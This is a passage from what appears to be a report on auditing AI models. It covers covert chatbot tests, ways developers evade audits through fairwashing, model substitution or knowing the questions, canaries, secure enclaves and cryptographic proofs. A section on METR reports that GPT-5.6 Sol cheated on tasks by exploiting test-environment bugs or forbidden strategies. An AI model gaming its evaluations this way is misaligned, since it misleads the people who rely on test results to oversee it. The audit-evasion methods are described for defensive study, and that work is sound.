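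The auditor first writes a plan that fixes the product, the number of questions, what counts as a dangerous answer and when the test ends. Without a plan, a persistent tester can nearly always find something. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1% of risky questions, an auditor has a 63% chance of seeing at least one in 100 attempts, and could then report that one without mentioning the other 99. To be able to prove later that the plan came first, the auditor can give a regulator a cryptographic hash of it before the test. The hash is a short code that would change if anyone changed a word of the plan, and the regulator can hold it without seeing the questions.

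The auditor opens ordinary accounts and pays for them as customers do. Free and paid users may get different models, so the type of account matters. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to obtain weapons instructions, so a private auditor that tests for this could lose its accounts or face a legal claim. An EU authority can use a cover identity, but a private auditor might need the developer to agree in advance to a number of undisclosed test accounts each year. The developer would then know to expect tests, but not when or from whom.

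The questions should be new. A developer can recognise one copied from a published benchmark, and the model may have seen the answer in training. The auditor also mixes the questions with everyday requests, which takes time. If one message in 20 is a test question, 300 test questions require 6,000 messages, and ten accounts each sending 40 messages a day would need 15 days. Sending the messages faster makes the test easier to notice, but the longer the test runs, the more likely the developer is to update the product before it ends.

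Companies usually detect testers through patterns. The testers' accounts may share payment details or opening dates, their questions may be too similar, or they may ask only about dangerous subjects. Some of these patterns also fit real criminals, so a developer that closes the accounts may just be enforcing its rules. The auditor should state in the test plan how a closed account will be counted.

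For each exchange, the auditor records the full conversation, the time, the type of account, the settings and the model name shown on the screen. Chatbot answers are partly random, so the auditor may not be able to reproduce one later. The auditor can deposit a hash of each day's records with the regulator to show that it didn't edit them afterwards. Experts then grade the answers, ideally without knowing which company's product they came from.

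When the test is over, the developer gets the findings and time to reply before the auditor publishes them. It can compare the conversations with its own logs, argue that a recipe would not work, or show that a filter failed for only a day. If the auditor finds an urgent flaw, it should tell the developer at once, even if that ends the test early. The auditor can keep some questions, similar to the ones it shares, for a later check.

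### Checking the official channel against the product

Ordinary accounts can also show whether a company gives an official auditor the same answers it gives its customers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers an auditor who has only the connection that the company provides. If the company alters its answers to meet the standard, this auditor can't distinguish it from an honest company. Asking more questions doesn't help, because every answer comes through the same connection. The paper cites a case from the 2024 European Parliament elections, when researchers found that TikTok's official data connection did not match its public app.

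Some mismatches occur without manipulation. The official connection to a hiring tool might have a field for gender, while the public form asks only for a name, so the auditor has to guess gender from the name. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used a method that guessed correctly for 94.2% of their French names. An auditor therefore has to estimate how many mismatches an honest company would produce, and suspect manipulation only if there are clearly more. The company must not influence that estimate, because it could inflate it to hide manipulation.

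Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method in a simulation. Their model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and it gave a positive answer for women 24% as often as for men. The auditor required at least 80%. The simulated company could appear to meet this standard by changing 32% of the negative answers it gave for women on the official channel. When 127 of the 750 queries were cross-checks, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

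A chatbot's wording varies anyway, so the auditor would compare refusal rates instead of individual answers. If the chatbot refused 290 of 300 chemistry questions through the official channel but only 240 through ordinary accounts, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. For the comparison to be valid, both channels would need the same filters and settings, and the company must not have recognised the ordinary accounts.

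### Why a known set of questions is fragile

A company that knows all the questions can pass by changing very few answers. In the balanced loan audit from Godinot and colleagues, changing two of the 400 answers was enough to hide a disparity of one percentage point. An unbalanced audit is even easier to cheat. If the smaller group has only 40 applications, changing one answer is enough, because it moves that group's approval rate by 2.5 points.

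To catch such changes, the auditor can include canaries, which are test items whose true answers it already knows. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of detecting the manipulation as

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ

Here *n* is the number of questions in the audit, *m* is the number of answers the company alters, *k* is the number of canaries, and *q* is the probability that the company can't tell a canary from any other question. A single canary exposes the manipulation with probability *qm*/*n*, so the term in brackets is the probability that it doesn't. Raising that term to the power *k* gives the probability that no canary exposes it.

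If a 400-question test has two altered answers and 20 canaries, and the company recognises none of the canaries, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰, or about 9.5%. If the company recognises one canary in five, the chance falls to 7.7%. Even if the company recognised none, the auditor would need 139 canaries, more than a third of the test, for a 50% chance of detection.

### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

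Instead of adding canaries, Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the real questions inside a much larger set. Their protocol could work as follows for the loan audit:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a candidate set of 2,000 applications.
2. The company runs its model on all 2,000 and stores the answers. It sends the auditor a digest, a code that commits it to those answers without revealing them.
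3. The auditor secretly draws 400 applications at random and adds a few canaries.
4. The auditor reads only the answers to those applications, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic way to read a database entry without its owner learning which one.
5. The auditor calculates the difference in approval rates and checks the canaries.

As an example of the fourth step, suppose the company has four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes a list with a 1 in the third position and 0 everywhere else, encrypts each number and sends the list to the company. The company multiplies each encrypted number by the matching answer and adds up the results, which this kind of encryption allows without decrypting anything. The total is an encrypted copy of the third answer, and only the auditor can decrypt it. The company did the same calculation on every entry,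 so it can't tell which one the auditor wanted.

The method is fast. Godinot and colleagues measured about a millisecond per retrieval from a 128-kibibyte database, which can hold roughly a million yes-or-no answers. The company also doesn't have to change its model or show the auditor more answers than it would in a normal audit.

A company that doesn't know which answers the auditor will read has to alter answers throughout the candidate set. It also needs a safety margin, because a random sample can show a larger gap than the full set. According to the paper's main theorem, the company can pass with probability at least 1 − *δ* if it alters this many answers:

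(*d* − *ε* + √(2 ln(4/*δ*)/*n*ₘᵢₙ)) × *N*ₘᵢₙ

In this formula, *d* is the true gap, *ε* is the permitted gap, *n*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smaller group in the auditor's sample and *N*ₘᵢₙ is its size in the candidate set. The square root is the safety margin. With 200 applications from each group in the sample and 1,000 from each in the candidate set, a 95% chance of passing requires a margin of 21 percentage points. To hide a gap one point over the permitted level, the company would alter 220 of the 2,000 answers, and 20 unrecognisable canaries would reveal the changes 90% of the time.

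The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, but it doesn't prove that fewer would fail. A company willing to gamble could alter ten answers, which would bring the gap in the full set down to the permitted level, and pass about half the time. Ten out of 2,000 is the same share as two out of 400, so 20 canaries would again catch it only 9.5% of the time. The chance of detection depends on the share of answers altered, so enlarging the candidate set raises it only if the company alters a larger share to gain a safety margin.

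The safety margin can also be impossible to reach. If the permitted gap is five points, the company can't get 21 points below it, because even removing the gap entirely would put it only five points below.

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three datasets, covering credit card customers, criminal defendants (COMPAS) and hate speech on Twitter. In each case they assumed that the company wanted to hide half of its gap. The table shows some results with 50 canaries.

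| Dataset and groups compared | Altered answers, questions known | Altered answers, questions hidden | Detection, questions known | Detection, questions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

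The detection rates are calculated from the canary formula rather than observed in real audits. The numbers of altered answers are also consistent with a company that removes its whole gap when the questions are hidden but only half of it when they are known. Such a company alters about twice the share of answers when the questions are hidden, which is why detection roughly doubles when there are few canaries. In the hate speech data, the smaller group makes up only 8% of the candidate set and the gap is tiny, so even 50 canaries almost never reveal the manipulation.

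The protocol needs the company's cooperation, because the company has to answer the whole candidate set and run the retrieval software. Godinot and colleagues developed it for measuring the fairness of yes-or-no classifiers. They expect it to extend to other measures if the auditor can calculate how much one answer affects the result. The candidate set must also resemble the cases the system handles in real use, or a pass is little evidence of how the system behaves there.

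Dangerous chemistry would be harder to test this way. The company knows that every question in the candidate set belongs to an audit, so it could refuse them all, even without knowing which answers the auditor reads. Canaries could expose this if they were borderline questions that the product normally answers, such as how a pesticide affects the nerves. The auditor could find out what the product normally says by asking through an ordinary account.

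The model could instead answer encrypted questions, which would make a shared candidate set unnecessary. Godinot and colleagues consider this impractical for now because it takes far more computation and often requires changing the model.

### What the auditor knows and the company doesn't

An auditor can also look for manipulation by testing the company's system on cases for which the auditor already has the correct answers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study this method in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. If the company's answers are wrong more often than a good model's would be, the auditor suspects that the company altered them. This fails if the auditor's data is public, because the company can then look for answers that meet the fairness limit and also agree with the data well enough to avoid suspicion. The researchers prove that such answers always exist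 under their assumptions.

Private data works better, but not always well enough. The experiments used US census records and photographs of celebrities, with audits of 100 to 5,000 cases. Companies could often hide an unfair gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the task was to recognise whether someone was smiling, the gap a company could hide shrank to zero as the audit grew, because good models rarely make mistakes on that task and altered answers stand out. On harder tasks, even good models make enough mistakes that altered answers are difficult to spot, and some unfairness stayed hidden however many cases the auditor used.

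These are pessimistic conditions for the auditor, because the company sees all the questions at once and knows that they come from an audit. But the study also identifies a case in which private data can't help at all. If the correct answers in the auditor's data are perfectly fair, the auditor can't distinguish an honest company from one that makes its answers fair just for the audit. A test for nerve agent recipes has a similar problem, because the correct response is a refusal, and a refusal added just for the auditor looks correct too. The auditor needs to know what the product tells its customers, and only a covert test can show this.

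An earlier paper, *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024), examines a company that answers honestly during an audit and changes its model afterwards. It assumes that the new model must repeat the answers the auditor has already seen, since the auditor could ask the same questions again. The paper shows that if a model has enough capacity to fit any set of answers, no method of choosing questions works better than picking them at random, because each answer constrains the company only on that one question.

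The difference between two groups' approval rates can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. For a model that can fit anything, an audit narrows this range only by the share of each group it checks. Checking 10% of both groups leaves a range of 1.8, so the company could later make the model almost as unfair as it liked. In experiments with four types of simple model, those with greater capacity generally left the company more room to change this difference. Large language models have far more capacity than any of these, which suggests that an auditor who repeats old questions learns little about how the model answers new ones. An auditor who returns after an update should therefore ask new questions.

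### Hiding the questions from an unreleased model's developer

The developer of an unreleased model can read the test questions unless the test runs somewhere it can't observe. The tester wants to keep its questions private, but the developer doesn't want to hand over the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes how these needs can conflict.

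*TRUCE* (2024) describes two possible solutions. A third party that both sides trust can receive the model and the questions and run the test on its own computers. Alternatively, the test can run in a trusted execution environment, often called a secure enclave. The hardware isolates this part of the computer and encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't look inside.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype of the second solution in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The enclave first signs a statement of which software it is running, and both sides check it. The developer then sends the model, and the auditor sends the questions and the scoring program, all encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave runs the test and releases only an overall score and signed evidence linking that score to the model and the test. Because the questions remain secret,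 the auditor can reuse them on the next model.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model whose weights Meta has published, on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. On ordinary processors, the enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. Each 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Compression also reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%, so testing a compressed model could underestimate what the full model can do.

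Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on graphics processors to cut the extra cost to perhaps five times that of normal use, but in 2025 these enclaves could not yet combine several processors to run the largest models. Both sides also have to trust the hardware manufacturer. Running the same test on different manufacturers' enclaves would make the score more credible, but it would put the questions and weights at greater risk because a flaw in any one enclave could expose them.

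The technique has since moved from public models to a commercial one. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 trial in which staff from UK AISI and Anthropic used an open-source model in place of one of Anthropic's own. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. The testers were AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, they tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased questions. Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's responses, and the testers could not see the weights.

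OpenMined makes the software used in the pilot, so it has an interest in presenting the pilot as a success. The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud service, so the secrecy depended on their technical protections rather than on an independent host. NIST is working with OpenMined to use the software in evaluations.

A secure enclave hides the questions, but not the fact that a test is taking place. In the Gemini pilot, each organisation submitted its material for approval, so the test could not have surprised Google DeepMind. A developer could also load a safer model than the one it plans to release, unless the auditor can check that the two are the same. If it loads the model without the product's filters, the test doesn't measure how well those filters work. And if the developer can't see which questions its model failed, it can't fix the problem until the tester reveals some of them.

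### Choosing the day through standing access

A tester with standing access to a developer's internal models can hide the timing of a test instead, because its connection stays open for months and the tester decides when to use it. The developer can still see the traffic, so thousands of questions arriving suddenly after weeks of inactivity would reveal the test. The tester can prevent this by sending 500 routine questions every working day and replacing them with the real test on a randomly chosen day.

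Standing access hides the day of the test but not the tester's identity. A developer could get around this by applying a stricter filter to the tester's connection all the time. The tester could reduce this risk by using the same connection as the developer's own staff, since a filter there would also disrupt the staff's work. Combining standing access with an enclave that is always ready would hide both the questions and the day of the test from the developer.

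Some government testers already have part of this arrangement. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as ongoing and voluntary. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic says US government researchers have also had access for continuing tests. Neither account mentions a right to choose the day of a test without telling the developer. Voluntary access can also end at any time. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 caused concern inside the institute and the British government, people told the *Financial Times*, eWeek reports.

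## Is the model tested the model in use?

A well-hidden test can still mislead if it measures a different model from the one customers use. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a name such as GPT-4o refers to a whole configuration, including the weights, the filters, the hardware and the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation). The developer can change any of these and keep the name, so a matching name does not show that the model tested is the model in use.

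### Innocent and deliberate differences

Auditors who test a model before release often get an early checkpoint, which the developer then trains further, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5. Updates continue after release. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o unusually likely to agree with users. OpenAI reversed it within four days, and the model's name stayed the same throughout. Developers also test changes on some customers first, so two people can get different systems on the same day.

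A service may also route requests to another model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) documents that Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 8 October. Other companies compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantisation), which saves memory and computing time but slightly changes the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a busy service might send requests to whichever version has spare capacity.

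Model substitution means giving the tester a different model from the one users get. A developer might give an auditor a more cautious model than the one it sells. Companies that sell access to other firms' models have a financial motive to substitute, since they can charge for a large model and run a small one. Such a company could pass a test by using the genuine model whenever it recognises a question from a public benchmark.

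The best-known public case is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta submitted a version to LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena described this version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Meta said in its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417, but the model people could download was different.

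heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta did not mention that the score didn't apply to the public model. LMArena then published more than 2,000 comparisons, in which the submitted version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena also tightened its policies and added the public version, which ranked 32nd according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

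LMArena could test the public version itself because Meta had published the weights. With a closed model, an auditor can usually compare only the answers.

### Comparing answers statistically

Because chatbot answers are partly random, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the overall pattern of answers from two endpoints, meaning two connections through which someone can reach a model. One version of their test works like this:

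1. The auditor chooses 25 prompts, for example the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs that the model has to continue.
2. The auditor sends each prompt to both endpoints ten times with the same settings, and keeps the first 50 tokens of each answer. This gives 250 answers from each endpoint.
3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token.
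4. The program adds the average count within each endpoint and subtracts twice the average count between the endpoints. If the averages are 12 and 14 within the endpoints and 10 between them, the distance is 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. For two copies of the same model it should be close to zero.
5. The program shuffles the 500 answers into two random groups many times and recalculates the distance, to see how large it gets by chance.
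6. The auditor reports a difference only if the real distance is larger than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones. This limits false alarms to 5%, a rate the auditor chooses before the test.

The auditor can save a closed model's answers during the access window and repeat the prompts after release, as long as the prompts stay secret.

In simulations, this sample size gave the test a median 77.4% chance of detecting models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or altered to put a hidden watermark in their text. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest compression, to 16 bits per weight. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, but detected swaps between closely related Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

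Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 of the endpoints failed. The test had a false alarm rate of 1%, so chance would explain less than one failure. Each audit cost under a dollar. Compression or a software error can also cause a failure, so failing doesn't prove fraud. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this connection and say that no provider saw the research before publication.

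### What the tests miss

Cai and colleagues looked for ways to evade such tests. When they took 20% of the answers from a compressed model and the rest from the original, the test did no better than chance. This is because the distance in step 4 is proportional to the square of the share of substituted answers, so at 20% it is only 0.2², or 4%, of its full size. An auditor would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution.

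Other text-based methods failed even when every answer came from the compressed model. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Benchmarks did little better, with the original 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scoring 78.2% on a general knowledge test and the compressed one 77.8%. Token probabilities gave a much stronger signal, but an auditor can use them only if the company reveals them and the auditor has a reference copy of the model.

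More recent tests use prompts chosen to bring out differences between models. *KBF* (2026) tests models on facts at the edge of their knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its experiments with no false alarms, and found that 7 of 28 reseller endpoints were inconsistent with the models advertised. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) searches for prompts on which even a tiny change to a model greatly alters the answers. Repeating those prompts detects subtle changes at a thirtieth of the cost of comparable methods, which makes daily monitoring affordable.

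A test can also make an honest company look dishonest. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists choices that providers make, usually without documenting them, such as how much randomness to allow and which default system prompt to use. A test that recognises only one correct set-up would treat all of these as substitution. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different underlying model 78% of the time and a small change in randomness only 8% of the time. But it also flagged the same model 61% of the time when the only change was between the lowest and highest settings for how much it reasons before each answer. Someone checking for fraud would call that a false alarm, though a safety auditor would want to know about the change, because a model that reasons for longer may solve harder problems.

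Frequent testing makes false alarms likely. With a 1% false alarm rate, an auditor who tests an unchanged model every day has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. The auditor can repeat the test with new samples after each alarm, since two false alarms in a row would happen only once in 10,000 pairs of tests. A pass is also weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' method to resellers, warns that a pass covers only the samples tested and doesn't certify that the company serves the right model.

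### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation provides signed evidence instead of statistical inference. A secure enclave loads the model and its software and computes a hash of each. The chip signs the hashes with a key that the computer's owner can't extract. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hashes with those in an audit report.

Schnabl and colleagues designed their system to cover use after the audit too. The audit's result goes into a public log together with the model's hash. When the developer later loads a model to serve customers, the enclave stops if the hash doesn't match. Each answer comes with evidence that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. If the developer wants to serve a compressed version, an enclave can do the compression and certify which original it came from, but this doesn't prove that the two models behave alike.

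In this prototype, everyone had to trust Amazon as the hardware company, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in secure hardware. Ristea and Mavroudis add that attestation does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system.

The overhead depends mainly on the chip. Using ordinary processors raised the cost of Schnabl and colleagues' prototype by a factor of 22, while the enclave itself raised it by a factor of 2.2. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on a recent graphics processor, using the chip's security features. With 64 simultaneous requests, those features reduced the number of tokens produced per second by less than 3%.

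No trial has yet covered a leading model serving the public. The Gemini pilot came closest, but it attested a test of a small commercial model, not the answers customers received. Ristea and Mavroudis say that attestation at commercial scale would also need a system for managing signing keys, which doesn't yet exist for AI. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research on similar hardware, but the stated purpose is to protect the company's weights and users' data.

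### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that commits it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then supplies a proof that those weights produce a particular answer to a particular prompt. The verifier can check the proof without having the weights and, if the proof is zero-knowledge, learns nothing about them.

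These proofs used to be far too slow. In 2022, one proof for a small image-recognition model took 41 minutes, according to Gao and colleagues. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a later system, zkLLM, on a language model with 7 billion parameters. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. Producing a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens.

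Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and a verifier could work out the weights from about 20,000 of them, so the system suits models with public weights. It also requires whole-number arithmetic, because a proof needs a single exact result and ordinary calculations round differently on different chips. The whole-number version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A company would have to serve that version, because a proof about it would not establish anything certain about the original.

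Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights. It has proved results from Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, at 111 tokens a second on one processor. But it works on windows of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only one token of the answer. It can also serve only a limited number of batches before its commitment to the weights runs out. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without this limit for commercial services. In that design, the work depends only on the parts of the model that a request uses.

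Other methods require less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes one that generates each part of a proof in a fraction of a millisecond by opening up selected paths through the network, but this reveals some of the weights. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method adds less than 1% to the running time of a Llama 2 model.

A regulator wouldn't need a proof for every answer. Suppose a company secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests, and a regulator picks 300 past answers at random and demands a proof for each. The chance that at least one came from the cheaper model is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. The company couldn't produce a valid proof for that answer, and it couldn't replace the answer because the customer already has it.

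### The same weights in a different system

Suppose an auditor has proof that a chatbot runs on the same weights the auditor tested. The company could still have turned off the chemistry filter, written a new system prompt telling the model to trust anyone who claims to be a chemist, or added a web search tool that could supply steps the model doesn't know. The weights would have the same hash in every case, but the risk of someone getting a nerve agent recipe would be different. Even well-meant instructions can backfire. Facchini cites a study in which telling a model to ignore content related to discrimination widened a racial gap in its answers.

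Attestation can cover filters, prompts and tools if they also run inside the enclave. A single hash for everything would be impractical because correcting one comma in the system prompt would change the hash. With separate hashes for the weights, filters, system prompt and tools, an auditor could see which part had changed, but would still have to judge whether the change mattered.

### How long a result lasts

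New York City requires employers to get a bias audit of AI hiring tools and accepts the result for up to a year. Facchini examined whether a result still holds after that long. In September 2025, four models decided how much to invest in start-ups that differed only in their founders' names and universities. A year later, providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1, still favoured graduates of elite universities, but only about four-fifths as strongly as before.

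The prompts were identical in both years, but Facchini couldn't determine what had changed at OpenAI. The 2025 test also didn't record the model name the service returned with each answer. Separate evidence shows that the set-up behind this dated version varies. Ristea and Mavroudis sent it 11,600 identical requests over two months in 2026, and OpenAI's servers returned 163 different configuration codes. OpenAI doesn't publicly explain exactly what the codes mean, so some may reflect only a different server.

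Developers don't reliably warn auditors about changes. The providers in Facchini's study promised between zero and six months' notice, and missed their deadlines in both cases that Facchini could check. Facchini concludes that an audit result is evidence only for the day of the test until someone knows how later changes affected it. He recommends that every answer carry a version number and that changes trigger new audits.

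A fixed expiry date would be simpler, but age is a poor measure of validity. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) observes that a 20-day-old benchmark result may already mislead if the product routes requests between models, while a 500-day-old study can still be reliable about what it measured. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) proposes repeating only the parts of an evaluation that a change affects. For the chemistry chatbot, that could mean the following:

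| Change | Results to test again | Results that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New or further-trained weights | Capability, tendencies and safeguards | Broad patterns found across many related models |
| Compressed weights | Refusal rates and tendencies | A finding that the model lacks the chemistry knowledge |
| New system prompt | Tendencies and refusals | Capability measured with thorough elicitation |
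| Changed filter | Safeguards | Capability measured with the filters off |
| New tool, such as web search | Capability and safeguards of the whole product | What the model knows without the tool |
| Routing to another model | Everything measured through the product | Results for the original model, where it is still in use |

Facchini's results support the exception in the first row. Models from all five providers favoured elite graduates in all 16 test runs, though by different amounts. An auditor could reasonably expect a successor model to have the same bias, but would have to measure the size of that bias again.

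Bad results tend to stay informative for longer than good ones. If an expert confirms that a model gave a working nerve agent recipe, that remains evidence about those weights for as long as anyone uses them, whereas a refusal may stop being informative when the developer next updates its filters. If a developer won't freeze a version or disclose what it changed, *When benchmark inferences do not compose* recommends a narrower or conditional approval. For a covert test, this could mean approving only what the auditor's accounts received on the dates of the test.

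## What do outputs show about what a model can do?

A dangerous answer, such as a confirmed nerve agent recipe, stays informative for longer than a refusal because it shows that the model can produce it. If testers get no recipe, the model may be unable to produce one, but it is also possible that a safeguard blocked it, the question was badly asked, or the model withheld the answer. According to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), the worst behaviour that testers find by trying different inputs is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

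A success also needs checking. On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses gets about a quarter right. A model may also have seen the answers in training, found them with a search tool or put them together from hints in the tester's questions. The source of the answers matters in a test of what the model itself knows, but it may not matter in a test of a product, because a customer could get them in the same way.

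### Testing the safeguards or the ability

Charnock and colleagues warn that a public product's safeguards can hide how capable the model is, so an auditor estimating the most the model can do needs a version without those safeguards.

Suppose experts find no usable recipes in 300 answers from the product, but find 60 in 300 answers from a helpful-only version with the filters off. The safeguards worked on these questions. But anyone who gets around the safeguards, or steals the weights and removes the safeguards, has a model that gives a usable recipe one time in five. The developer needs the helpful-only result to decide how strong its safeguards and security should be.

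The model's written reasoning, if the developer shares it, can help explain a failure. A model that works out the method and then declines to give it has the ability, while one that reasons carefully towards a method that wouldn't work may not. Most customers never see the full reasoning, so a covert tester usually has to judge from the answer alone.

The number of attempts also affects the result, and the right number depends on the threat. If a model writes a working software exploit in 5% of attempts, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one. An attacker can run all 50 and keep one that works, so the 92% is the more relevant figure. Someone following a chemical recipe can't easily try 50 versions, so the success rate of a single attempt matters more.

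### How the software around a model changes its score

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a score can depend on the test software. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported results for two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). A harness is the software that shows the model each game and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

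| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A tester who used the Standard harness and low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that can score 99.9%. Spending more wouldn't necessarily have revealed the error, because the run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000, while the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000.

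OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead of cutting it, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in settings that make its models look better, but ARC Prize found an even larger gap in percentage points in its own tests of Astra.

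ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with features that its developer designed for it. Comparing scores across the two can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

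For an audit of dangerous abilities, the higher score is usually more relevant, because people who misuse a product can use the developer's own settings. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, both retain reasoning and summarise long conversations. If safeguards don't block the answers, a covert tester with an ordinary account may therefore see more of a model's ability on a long task than an official tester who hurriedly connects it to generic software.

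### When a model cheats

METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3, 71 and over 270 hours) came from the same attempts and differ only in how METR treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR believes the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

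Cheating can be evidence of ability, depending on what the auditor wants to know. A model that extracts a hidden answer instead of writing the requested program has shown some skill at getting past restrictions, which matters to someone worried about hacking, but it has not shown that it could write the program. An auditor should therefore record the exploit as evidence about hacking and mark the programming task as unsolved.

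METR judged Sol's overall ability from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, rather than from any of the three estimates. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. That conclusion may well be right, but the outside assessment depended partly on OpenAI's own results.

Also, once a model solves nearly every task in a test, its score shows only the minimum level of its ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Their update of METR's tests added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations,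 and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A high score on tasks that software can check may overstate how useful a model is for other work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google show models completing much shorter tasks than benchmark trends suggest. These records are imperfect evidence, because they depend on which tasks staff hand over and how well they instruct the model. Still, Naam's argument is a reason not to treat success on a coding test as proof that a model could run a whole research project.

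### How many harmless answers are enough

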